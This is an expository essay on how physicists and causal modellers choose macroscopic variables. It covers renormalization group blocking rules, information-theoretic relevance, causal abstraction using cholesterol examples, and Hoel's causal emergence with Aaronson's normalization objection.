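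The physicist chooses how to group the spins. Keeping every third spin of the chain instead of every second gives tanh K′ = tanh³K, so K = 1 becomes 0.47 instead of 0.66. Neither coupling is more correct, since they describe spins at different spacings.

In two dimensions the rule also affects which kinds of coupling appear. If someone removes every second spin of a square lattice in a checkerboard pattern, summing over each removed spin links its four neighbours. When the original lattice is at its critical coupling of 0.441, one step produces a coupling of 0.275 between nearest remaining spins, another of 0.137 between second neighbours, and a third of −0.036 that involves four spins at once. Further steps add more. For this reason *Conformal invariance in two-dimensional percolation* calls the simplicity of the one-dimensional case misleading. Physicists usually have to discard most of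 the new couplings, which can make the answer inaccurate. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) reports that one such approximation, which Wilson tried in 1975, agreed poorly with the exact results.

Another rule divides the lattice into two-by-two blocks and gives each block the sign of its majority, with a coin toss for ties. This rule produces different couplings, so its fixed point lies at different values. The exponents should be the same, because ν describes how the material's correlation length changes with temperature, which doesn't depend on how the spins are divided into blocks.

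The agreement holds only for rules that have a suitable fixed point, and the rule of just removing spins has none in two dimensions. At the critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model, correlations fall with distance r as r^(−1/4). If every second spin in each direction is kept, the new neighbours are spins that were two places apart, so their correlation is about 16 percent lower, but at a fixed point it would stay the same. Repeating this rule makes a critical magnet look increasingly like a hot one. Majority voting avoids the problem because the sign of a block is a new variable rather than the value of one old spin.

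Majority voting fails for antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. A perfectly ordered two-by-two block has two spins up and two down, so a coin toss decides its sign and the coarse-grained description loses the order. van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, discuss this case and conclude that physicists must "custom-make" the rule for each new situation. One remedy is to use a five-spin block of a more suitable shape. Another, when there is no magnetic field, is to swap the names "up" and "down" on every second site, which makes the antiferromagnet mathematically equivalent to an ordinary magnet. The material determines whether a rule works, but the physicist needs some idea of what kind of order to look for before choosing one.

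### Rules that leave no energy function

Van Enter and colleagues also prove that some standard rules fail in a more basic way, because the probabilities they give for the blocks do not come from any energy function. Renormalization needs such a function, which is a list of couplings whose total effect on any one spin is finite. One always exists on a finite lattice if every arrangement of blocks is possible, but it may not exist on an infinite lattice.

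The failure comes from the spins that the rule hides. Suppose a rule keeps every second spin in each direction, and the kept spins are fixed in an alternating pattern of up and down. Their influences on the hidden spins cancel. At low temperature the hidden spins can then line up in either direction, and kept spins very far away can determine which. The hidden spins in turn affect the kept spin at the centre. Its probabilities therefore depend on spins at any distance, even when all the kept spins in between are fixed, which no reasonable energy function allows.

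Van Enter and colleagues prove that this happens at low temperature when a rule keeps evenly spaced spins in two or more dimensions. It also happens for majority voting on seven-by-seven blocks in two dimensions and, at any magnetic field strength, for averaging over blocks of even width. A coarse-graining can look natural and still leave out something that the remaining variables depend on, much as a coarse-graining that is not closed leaves out information about the future.

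These results do not refute the physics of critical points. According to Arz, the proven failures mainly concern low temperatures, and it is still unknown whether the usual rules are well defined at a continuous transition. Arz avoids the failures by defining the step through the limit of a sequence of ever larger finite lattices. He proves that this step is well defined and continuous for interactions that weaken fast enough with distance, but leaves the existence of a nontrivial fixed point to later work.

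Other recent proofs are partial. *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations* (2026) proves that the Ising model approaches the trivial fixed points away from criticality. It also notes that an earlier landmark proof about the critical two-dimensional model relies on exact identities special to that model, and so does not explain universality. *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026) derives rigorous limits on the exponents of any theory that has certain symmetries and exactly two relevant quantities. Applying these limits to the three-dimensional Ising model requires assuming that such a theory describes it, and the support for that assumption comes from universality, experiment and simulation. Universality therefore remains better supported by measurement than by proof.

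### Deriving the rule instead of choosing it

If the right grouping is a fact about the system, we should be able to calculate it. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) propose a criterion in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*. They take a small block of the system, set aside a buffer zone around it, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment. They define the best variable for the block as the one that has the most mutual information with the environment. The buffer keeps short-range correlations from counting.

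Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained neural networks to find this variable from sampled arrangements of a system. For a two-by-two block of Ising spins, the networks gave equal weight to all four spins, which is Kadanoff's original rule. By repeating the step on a 128 by 128 lattice, they located the critical temperature to within 1 percent and estimated ν as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact two-dimensional value of 1.

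Their second, harder test used the dimer model, in which short rods cover the links of a lattice so that every site touches exactly one rod. Physicists know from a mathematical argument that the large-scale variables are something like the strength of an electric field in each direction, rather than the rods themselves. The networks found these fields without being given the argument. They also ignored extra spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added in tightly bound pairs, which made a conspicuous pattern but carried no information over long distances. A standard network, trained only to reproduce the statistics of its data, selected different patterns. The result therefore depended on the criterion, and a general instruction to compress the data would not have been enough.

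Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explain why the method succeeds. They look for a compressed description H of a block V that minimizes

I(V; H) − β I(H; E),

where E is the environment and β here is the value placed on information about it, not the critical exponent. When β is small, the best description keeps nothing. As β rises, features enter the description one at a time, at definite values. Gordon and colleagues prove that the first feature to enter is the most relevant one in the sense of renormalization. For the critical two-dimensional Ising model it is the magnetization. Two definitions of relevance, one from physics and one from the theory of data compression, thus give the same answer.

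The proof assumes short-range interactions and a very thick buffer. The networks of Koch-Janusz and Ringel likewise needed no equations, but they did need the position of each spin, and their users chose the size of the block and how many values its new variable could take. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand", which in their case is predicting distant regions. Those regions belong to the system, so this criterion is less personal than an observer's interests, but a physicist still has to choose it. Natural latents, a proposal about when independent minds will form the same concepts, rest on the related idea that good variables capture what separate parts of the world share.

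### Parameters that remain measurable

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) ask which changes to a model's microscopic parameters an experimenter could still detect from coarse observations. They measure this with the Fisher information, which indicates how easily data can distinguish two nearby parameter settings.

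In their first example, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the rates at which a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites in either direction. An experimenter who looks after one step can measure all seven equally well. After several steps, the combinations that are easiest to measure are the rate at which new particles appear, the average drift, and the diffusion constant, or how fast the particles spread. The other combinations become harder and harder to measure. If the number of particles is fixed and symmetry rules out drift, only the diffusion constant matters in the long run. This helps explain why a single number describes how ink spreads in water and how perfume spreads in air. The simplification does not require a critical point.

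Machta and colleagues' second example is a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters, a magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. They simulated 64 by 64 spins at the critical point and supposed that the experimenter sees fewer and fewer of them. The distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the field stayed almost as easy to measure. The remaining combinations of parameters became harder to measure by a constant factor at each step. The parameters that stayed measurable are exactly the ones that physicists call relevant in renormalization theory.

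These results depend on what the experimenter observes. Machta and colleagues do not expect such a ranking if experiments measure one parameter at a time. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) makes the general point that, without observations, there is no natural measure of the distance between two settings of a model's parameters.

The method also addresses a slightly different question from the one about macrostates. A coarse-graining groups the states of one system, while Machta and colleagues in effect group different possible systems that behave alike. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first state-space compression and the second parameter-space compression, and it attributes the tendency of differently built neural networks to form similar internal representations to the second. A physicist who knows that only the diffusion constant matters can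 tell which materials to treat as the same, but not, from that alone, how to partition the microstates.

### What does universality explain?

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that universality cannot be explained by following the molecules of any one material. A complete account of carbon dioxide would not explain why iron fluoride has the same exponents. He thinks explaining universality means showing that the differences between materials don't matter, which requires treating the systems as infinite. Van Enter and colleagues confirm the mathematical part of this claim. Every thermodynamic quantity in a finite system varies smoothly with temperature, so strictly speaking a finite system has no phase transition. Since real materials are finite, Batterman concludes that the explanation requires an unrealistic assumption.

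Critics such as Jeremy Butterfield reply that a large finite magnet already behaves almost exactly as the infinite one does. The finite magnet's correlation length cannot exceed its size, so its magnetization curve has a slightly rounded corner where the infinite magnet has a sharp one. With 10²³ atoms, the rounding is far too small to notice. The critics also point out that a renormalization calculation starts from a microscopic model, so it uses facts about the parts to show that most details don't matter.

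The critics have the better argument about infinity, since an approximation can explain well without being literally true. But Batterman is right that the explanation has to compare many possible systems. Neither position implies that the variables are privileged outright. Both sides accept that microscopic differences fade near a critical point, and both are discussing behavior at large distances.

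### Systems without distance or scale symmetry

All these methods need a system that comes in parts, and all but the method of Machta and colleagues also need some notion of which parts are near each other. Nearness doesn't always have to be assumed, because if someone shuffled the labels of the spins in an Ising chain, a physicist could recover their order by checking which spins interact. But if someone listed the chain's complete microstates only by arbitrary numbers, the list would not identify any spins to put in order. The two-bit system from the discussion of closure has parts, but it is too small to have distant surroundings, so renormalization cannot help choose among its closed groupings.

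Networks are an intermediate case. Rizi describes a network in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. As that chance rises past a threshold, a single cluster suddenly grows to include a sizeable share of all the nodes, in a phase transition much like that of a magnet. The network has no spatial layout, but the number of links between two nodes could serve as their distance. These distances are very short, however. In a random network of a million people with ten acquaintances each, about six steps reach nearly everyone, so a block with a thick buffer around it would leave hardly any environment to predict.

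*Information topology identifies emergent model classes* notes the further restriction that the usual procedure works mainly for systems that look the same at different scales, as a magnet does at its critical point. Away from such points, renormalization still gives an answer, but a less specific one. Distant blocks become nearly independent, and the average over many of them follows a bell curve whatever the parts are like. Van Enter and colleagues trace this side of the subject back to Gauss and De Moivre. The bell-curve result gives physicists a good reason to describe ordinary matter by averages and totals, which partly explains why temperature works in so many materials, but it doesn't determine which quantities to average.

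Brains and economies are harder still, because they have important structure at many scales and long-range connections between their parts. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many sciences lack a clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, and that physicists' coarse-graining methods cannot be applied to them as systematically. But they found similar rankings of parameters in models from such fields, including one of signalling inside cells. A biologist can therefore use the method to learn that only a few combinations of a model's parameters affect a given experiment, but would still have to choose the experiment and the variables for the model.

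## When is a high-level variable fit to be called a cause?

A variable that helps people predict a system can still mislead them about how to change it. Total cholesterol is the standard example. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes experiments that used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol. Higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The paper's explanation is that the total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it.

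Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's risk of heart disease, in percent, is 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL, and total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL. A patient's total could rise from 180 to 200 through different changes in LDL and HDL.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | LDL − HDL | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 130 | 50 | 180 | 80 | 18% |
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| Diet B | 130 | 70 | 200 | 60 | 16% |
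| Diet C | 140 | 60 | 200 | 80 | 18% |

All three diets set total cholesterol to 200. Diet A raises the risk, diet B lowers it and diet C leaves it unchanged, so "the effect of setting total cholesterol to 200" doesn't refer to anything definite.

The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, which uses invented probabilities, the same medium total gives a heart disease risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. They say an honest answer would report the whole range, average over the possibilities weighted by their estimated likelihood, or admit that nobody can tell. A randomized trial would instead produce a single figure that depends on how the trial happened to change the total. Researchers could not tell this from the results, and recruiting more patients would not help.

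### Grouping microstates by their effects

A high-level variable avoids the problem, for a given outcome, if all the microstates that share one of its values have the same effect on that outcome. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, turn this condition into a way of building variables. They put microstates i and j in the same group exactly when

P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j)),

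where T is the outcome and man(i) means physically putting the system into microstate i. They call the resulting groups the causal partition. In the cholesterol example, the variable that emerges is LDL minus HDL. Every patient with a difference of 80 has a risk of 18 percent, whatever the total.

The condition resembles closure, but the researcher names a separate outcome instead of predicting the next macrostate, and the probabilities describe what happens when someone sets the microstate rather than observes it.

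That second difference matters in Chalupka and colleagues' example. An observer sees black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and then either performs some behavior or doesn't. Horizontal bars make the behavior more likely. Drawing a vertical bar on an image would not change the behavior, but a hidden factor produces both vertical bars and the behavior, so vertical bars predict the behavior as well as horizontal bars do.

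Testing every image separately is impractical, since even a grid of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible images. Researchers can instead start by grouping images that support the same prediction in observational data. Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal partition almost always merges some of these groups without splitting any. With two kinds of bar there are at most four groups, so one experiment on each group is enough. Exceptions require a numerical coincidence in which the hidden factor exactly cancels a difference between two images' effects.

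The theorem takes the outcome as given, but sometimes the researcher has to simplify the outcome too. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the result to continuous quantities by sorting their values into bins. The researcher has to choose the bin width, and wider bins count more microstates as having the same effect.

### A new outcome changes the partition

A later paper, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015), simulates the activity of 100 neurons as similar images are shown. A horizontal bar has an 80 percent chance of making half of the neurons fire in a single pulse, and a vertical bar has the same chance of making those neurons fire in a rhythm of 30 beats per second. The images don't affect the other neurons, which often fire rhythmically anyway. From 10,000 images and the scrambled recordings, an algorithm recovers the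 four causal classes of image: horizontal bar, vertical bar, both and neither. It also leaves out the other neurons' rhythm, which is conspicuous in the recordings but unrelated to the images.

A researcher who cares only about the pulse needs just two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. For the rhythm, the two classes are images with and without a vertical bar. Neither variable can replace the other. After a vertical bar is added to an image, the chance of a pulse is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and zero if it doesn't. "Contains a vertical bar" is therefore as ambiguous for the pulse as total cholesterol is for heart disease.

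In the cholesterol example, too, the right variable depends on the effect. For a disease that depends only on HDL, it is HDL. For the reading on a blood test that cannot distinguish HDL from LDL, it is total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines describe a case in which total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease but no definite effect on another disease. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) builds this dependence into its notation, where a cause has a coarsening only with respect to a stated effect.

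Once the outcome is fixed, though, the method can recover categories that people already use. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses an application to wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. One of the groups of temperature patterns the method produced corresponded to El Niño, which climate scientists conventionally define by the average temperature in a rectangle of ocean. The researchers had chosen the region and the two quantities, but had not given the algorithm a definition of El Niño.

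### When two causal models agree

Scientists usually want a whole high-level model, in which several variables affect one another. Rubenstein and colleagues define when such a model is consistent with a more detailed one. Both are structural equation models, in which each variable has an equation that computes its value from its causes and random noise. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value.

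The definition uses two maps. The map τ translates each detailed state into a high-level state, and the map ω translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the high-level one. The models agree if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_L under do(i)) = P_H under do(ω(i)),

where P_L and P_H are the probabilities of the detailed and high-level states. Every high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that the high-level model never describes an action that nobody could carry out.

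Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the equation as requiring two methods of calculation to give the same result. For diet A, a researcher could work out the effects on LDL, HDL and the heart, then translate the result into high-level terms. Alternatively, the researcher could translate the diet into "set total cholesterol to 200" and use the high-level model to calculate the risk. The first method gives 20 percent for diet A and 16 percent for diet B. The second must give the same answer for both, because both diets have the same translation. So no high-level model based on total cholesterol can be right about both.

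Now suppose the hospital offers only diets that change LDL and leave HDL at 50. The risk in percent is then always one tenth of the total, so the two routes give the same result and total cholesterol is a good causal variable. The patients' bodies are the same as before, and only the list of allowed interventions is shorter.

Beckers and Halpern think this freedom goes too far. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can each qualify as a high-level version of the other. They also object to letting researchers choose ω independently of τ, since a convenient choice can hide real differences between the models. In their stricter definition, τ determines ω. A detailed intervention counts as setting a high-level variable to some value only if τ maps the detailed states it leaves open onto exactly the high-level states with that value.

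They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version. It divides the detailed variables into non-overlapping clusters, each of which determines one high-level variable, though some detailed variables may be dropped. For example, a model of an election might replace 99 voters with three groups of 33 and record only how many votes each group casts for a proposal. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets that group's total, but fixing only one person's vote has no high-level counterpart.

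Two high-level variables may be impossible to set independently if the clusters of low-level variables they summarize overlap. Suppose someone describes a grid of 100 by 100 pixels with two ordinary counts, the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half.

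These definitions test a proposed high-level model but do not select one. The detailed model itself, unchanged, also passes the test, for instance. *Abstracting Causal Models* accepts that which differences are inessential is partly "in the eye of the beholder". Researchers use the same framework to test whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm, but they too have to propose the algorithm first. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) still describes learning the high-level variables as a key open challenge. Earlier methods needed someone to specify all of these variables in advance. The paper's method can infer missing ones when the relationships are linear, but it needs some to start from.

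### How much disagreement is acceptable?

Few high-level models in science agree exactly with the detailed facts. The ideal gas law, for example, is only approximately true of real gases, but people still rely on it. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two routes end up. Their simplest measure is the largest gap across all allowed interventions and background conditions.

If diets A, B and C are allowed and the high-level model predicts a risk of 18 percent at a total of 200, the largest gap between that prediction and any diet's risk is two percentage points. If the hospital adds a diet that takes LDL to 180 and HDL to 20, with a risk of 26 percent, the best single prediction becomes 21 percent and the largest gap grows to five points.

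The size of a gap depends on how someone measures distance between outcomes. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of measure open because it is "application-dependent". They imagine two researchers with the same data, one of whom ignores errors about gender while the other ignores errors about height. The two could disagree about which high-level model is better without disagreeing about any fact. Similarly, a clinic that acts only when a patient's risk passes 30 percent could treat total cholesterol as an exact guide to its decisions about these four diets.

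Taking the largest gap may also be too strict. Someone could bring a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do that. Beckers and colleagues allow for this with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that a high-level intervention will happen in each possible way. Setting the total to 200 produces an average risk of 19.6 percent if nine patients in ten get diet A and the rest get diet B, and 16.4 percent if the proportions are reversed. Hoel's equal weighting of microstates is another such distribution, and the choice of weights is central to Eberhardt and Lee's critique of causal emergence.

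Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, doubt that practitioners will agree on the weights. They describe two identical shops that sell the same two products. Suppose one product costs $10 and the other $2, and sales of each vary independently by the same amount. Both owners want to know how total sales affect revenue.

- The first owner raises total sales while keeping the mix of products that usually goes with each total. Each extra sale adds $6 on average.
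- The second owner leaves the expensive product alone and advertises the cheap one. Each extra sale adds $2.

Their past records look the same, and in those records an extra sale goes with an extra $6. The second owner's experiment disagrees with the records only because of how the owner raised the total. No hidden factor was driving both sales and revenue, though the owner might suspect one because that is the usual explanation when an experiment and past records disagree.

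Zhu and colleagues suggest using the mix that already occurs, as the first owner did, unless there is a better reason to choose another. They call this a natural intervention. It gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the population. If sales of the cheap product varied more than sales of the expensive one, the answer would be less than $6, even with the same prices. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) also removes the ambiguity by assigning a specific mix of detailed interventions to each high-level one.

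### Red or scarlet?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo reached a similar condition in a 1992 paper on mental causation. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. Yablo argued that the triangle's being red has a better claim to be the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. In his terms, red is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes everything that made a difference to the pecking and leaves out what didn't. "Scarlet" is too specific to be proportional, and "colored" is too broad.

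James Woodward later restated proportionality in terms of interventions. Roughly, a description of a cause should tell us how the effect would change if the cause changed, without adding distinctions that make no difference. Chalupka and colleagues have a nearly identical rule, that two values of a causal variable should differ only if their effects do. By their rule, the cause of the pulse is the presence of a horizontal bar. Splitting it into "with a vertical bar" and "without one" would be correct but would add nothing about what causes the pulse.

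Proportionality and ambiguous manipulation are closely connected. "Make the triangle scarlet" is a clear instruction, and the pigeon will peck every time. "Make it some color other than scarlet" is ambiguous, because the pigeon will peck at crimson but not at green. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" therefore fails the equal-effects test, while one with the values "red" and "not red" passes.

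This result depends on which colors are possible. If the trainer has only scarlet and blue triangles, "scarlet or not" predicts the pecking as well as "red or not", for the same reason that total cholesterol works in a hospital whose diets change only LDL. The choice of effect matters here too. If the effect is a camera's reading of the exact shade, scarlet and crimson produce different readings, so red is too broad.

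Grouping by effect can also produce odd variables. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever it hears a bell. A red triangle and a ringing bell then have the same effect, so the method puts them in one group, although they have little else in common. This group is correct for predicting or controlling pecking, but it would be useless for almost anything else, such as predicting which way the pigeon will look. A variable like temperature is unusual because it passes the test, at least approximately, for a great many outcomes.

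### Which actions count as interventions?

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, treats the choice of variables as a practical matter. For Dong, an intervention on a variable is well-defined for a particular study if the variable has a sufficiently definite effect on the outcome of interest and the researchers can work out that effect from the intervention with the resources they have. The effect may vary somewhat. Two habitats with the same biodiversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity can still serve as a cause of stability in a study of habitats whose species interact in similar ways. Dong therefore prefers to ask whether a study should use a variable as a cause, rather than whether the variable is one.

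Dong also identifies an ambiguity that more data will not remove. Scientists agree on what total cholesterol consists of, so they can replace it with LDL and HDL when the total is misleading, but they do not agree on what race consists of. If race is a matter of biology, changing someone's race means changing genes, and if it is a matter of upbringing, it means changing something else. These changes may have different effects, and no experiment can determine which of them is a change of race.

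A deeper difficulty is that researchers can protect almost any causal model from refutation by being selective about what counts as an intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) demonstrates this with another cholesterol example. In the paper's units, a measure of heart disease averages 2 × LDL − HDL, and LDL and HDL vary independently by the same amount. In past data, the measure rises by an average of half a unit for each unit of total cholesterol, so a model in which the total is the cause predicts that raising the total by one unit will raise the measure by half a unit. But if someone raises the total by one unit by raising LDL alone, the measure rises by two units on average.

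A defender of the model can reply to this apparent refutation that a genuine intervention on total cholesterol must leave everything else unchanged, including how heart disease depends on the total. The LDL diet changed that relationship, so on this view it was not an intervention on total cholesterol alone. Only diets that give the predicted result qualify, such as one that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this natural-sounding rule, every model that fits the observational data passes every test.

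They also prove that the problem is hard to avoid. Consider four reasonable requirements:

- An action that has exactly the results the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions are under discussion.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count.

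Any rule that meets all four is circular in the same way, so a model can be refuted only if researchers give up at least one. They could, for example, treat every action as an intervention on a single variable in the model. The LDL diet then counts as setting total cholesterol, and because its result differs from the prediction, it refutes the model. Or they could count only the simplest way of bringing about a change. Researchers therefore need to say, before they see the results, what would count as setting a variable.

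### What is left to choose

Closure left five candidates in the system of two independent bits. Grouping states by their effect on a given outcome leaves exactly one, but which one depends on the outcome. Someone who wants to control the first bit's next value needs to set only that bit. To control whether the bits will be equal, they need to set only whether the bits are equal now. To control whether both will be 0, they have to keep all four states separate, because each leads to that result with a different probability.

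We could try to avoid choosing an outcome by including all of them, grouping two microstates only if they have the same effect on the system's entire next state. Chalupka and colleagues define a partition of this kind for any detailed cause and effect. It works well in the four-state system that never leaves state 4, where it merges states 1, 2 and 3 because their effects are identical, and no one has to specify that there should be two groups. In the two-bit system, however, it merges nothing. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may be barely broader than the microstates, and they treat the existence of useful high-level causes as an empirical question.

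In classical mechanics, two different microstates of an isolated gas never lead to the same later microstate. Grouping microstates by the later microstate they lead to would therefore keep every microstate separate, and temperature would not be one of the resulting variables. Temperature is a good causal variable only for less detailed outcomes, such as the reading on a thermometer or whether an egg cooks.

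High-level causes are therefore privileged relative to a criterion, which must specify an outcome, a set of allowed interventions and usually a tolerance for error. Causal facts determine which variables meet the criterion. A doctor who prefers to use total cholesterol cannot make diets A and B have the same effect on the heart, but can study another outcome, offer fewer diets or accept a larger error.

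## Can a macroscale have more causal power than its parts?

Some philosophers doubt that high-level variables cause anything. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument assumes that microscopic events are sufficient for every physical effect. If the atoms in Romeo's body and surroundings are enough to make him climb a wall, his wish to reach Juliet contributes nothing further. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* explains that causal power at both levels would be twice what is needed to produce the effect, so the argument assigns all of it to the lowest level. Desires and cholesterol levels would then be shorthand for the real, microscopic causes.

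In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a theory they called causal emergence. They score each description of a system, in bits, by how strongly its present states influence its next ones. If a coarse-graining scores higher than the microstates, they conclude that the macroscale has more causal power. Hoel accepts that the microscale fixes every higher-level description, but argues that one of those descriptions can still be a better causal model. He told Quanta Magazine that "my atoms made me do it" might be provably false.

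The theory would also determine which coarse-graining to use. Someone could score every partition of a system's states and choose the one with the highest score, without first naming an outcome or deciding how many groups to allow. Hoel suggests this might pick out the natural scales of rocks, tsunamis and planets, and *When the map is better than the territory* proposes searching the brain for "privileged scales" in the same way.

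Hoel gives the example of two groups of ten neurons. When a neuron in the first group fires, it usually makes one of several neurons in the second group fire, but which one is unpredictable. If six neurons in the first group fire, someone who knows exactly which six can say little about which neurons will fire in the second group, but can predict fairly reliably from the count alone that six of them will.

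### Effective information

The score is called effective information. To calculate it, set the system to each of its N states equally often and find the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that follows. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, then

EI = (1/N) Σ pᵢⱼ log₂(N pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pₖⱼ),

where the outer sum runs over all pairs i and j. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives this formula and points out that it contains nothing but the transition matrix, so the result doesn't depend on which states the system happens to visit.

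The score can be low for two reasons. One is noise, which makes a state's effects unpredictable. The other is that different states may have the same effects, so it makes little difference which of them someone sets. The theory measures these with two quantities:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ N

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ N

Determinism is 1 if each state always leads to one particular next state, and degeneracy is 1 if all states always lead to the same next state. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy, and effective information is effectiveness times log₂ N, where N is the number of states. A reliable light switch has an effectiveness of 1 and an effective information of 1 bit. A reliable dimmer with 256 settings also has an effectiveness of 1, but its effective information is 8 bits because it has more settings.

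To score a coarse-graining, Hoel averages the rows of the microstates in each group, adds up their columns, and applies the same formula to the smaller matrix. Grouping always lowers log₂ N, but it can raise effectiveness by more than enough to compensate. Causal emergence is the resulting net gain.

### Seven states that scramble and one that stays put

Hoel's main example is a system with eight states. The system jumps from any of the first seven to one of those seven with equal probability, and it never leaves the eighth.

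Suppose an experimenter sets all eight states equally often. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the eight, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty. Someone who learns that the experimenter set one of the first seven can rule out only the eighth as the next state, which removes log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. Someone who learns that the experimenter set the eighth has no uncertainty left, which removes all 3 bits. The average is

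(7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8 = 0.54 bits.

(The paper prints 0.55.) Determinism is 0.18 and degeneracy is zero, so noise accounts for the whole shortfall from 3 bits.

We can group the first seven states into one macrostate, A, and put the eighth in another, B. Each macrostate then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next macrostate, and knowing the present one removes all of it. The macroscale scores 1 bit and the microscale 0.54 bits. Under the theory, the 0.46-bit difference is causal emergence.

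The gap widens as the scrambled group grows. With 999 scrambled states and one that always leads back to itself, the microscale scores about 0.01 bits, while the two-state macroscale still scores 1 bit.

A macroscale can score higher than its microscale even without noise. In a variant by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. Determinism is now 1, but degeneracy is 0.82, so the microscale again has an effectiveness of 0.18 and scores 0.54 bits. *When the map is better than the territory* describes a network of six perfectly reliable logic gates that scores 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits after grouping, again because grouping removes degeneracy.

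Coarse-graining a system can lower its score as well as raise it. The 2013 paper includes a noisy network of four on-off variables that scores 1.15 bits in full detail. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, combining the variables in pairs raises the score to 1.55 bits if the pairs' joint values are sorted one way and lowers it to 0.18 bits if they are sorted another way. The measure therefore distinguishes between coarse-grainings, as a criterion for privileged ones must.

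### Macrostates as codes

Hoel explains the gain by comparing a system to a communication channel. A sender chooses an input, the channel garbles it with known probabilities, and a receiver sees the output. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the most that any choice of frequencies can achieve:

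C = max I(X; Y), taken over all probability distributions of the input X.

Hoel compares a system to a communication channel. In this comparison, the present state is the input, the next state is the output, and the transition matrix describes the channel. A macroscale is a code that avoids the channel's noise. For example, the four-state system moves randomly among three states but never leaves the fourth. A sender with 12 bits to transmit could let each state stand for two bits and finish in six steps, but would almost certainly make errors. Using only the two macrostates would take 12 steps and produce no errors. This code carries 1 bit per step, which is the channel's capacity.

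The comparison is correct, but it weakens the claim it was meant to support. Channel capacity is a property of the microscopic transition matrix, and Shannon's result is about choosing inputs well for a fixed channel. A sender could achieve the same error-free bit per step by using only states 1 and 4, without grouping any inputs. Hoel acknowledges that a system's "causal capacity", the best score any allowed model of it can reach, never exceeds its channel capacity.

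Another of Hoel's examples shows the same thing without any grouping. Six of the system's eight states lead to all eight with equal probability, while states 7 and 8 each lead only to themselves. Effective information is 0.63 bits for the whole system but 1 bit for a model that leaves out the six noisy states, because the experimenter then performs only the two interventions with reliable effects.

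### Aaronson's objection

Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), calls causal emergence "a normalization issue". Hoel's calculation uses a uniform distribution at each scale, but the two distributions describe different experiments. Setting all eight microstates equally often sets macrostate A, which contains seven of them, seven times in eight. Setting A and B equally often sets the eighth microstate, the only one in B, half the time instead of one time in eight.

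The advantage disappears if both scales use the same experiment. When A has weight 7/8 and B has weight 1/8, the next macrostate is uncertain by

(7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8 = 0.54 bits.

The present macrostate removes all of that uncertainty, so the macroscale scores 0.54 bits, exactly as the microscale did.

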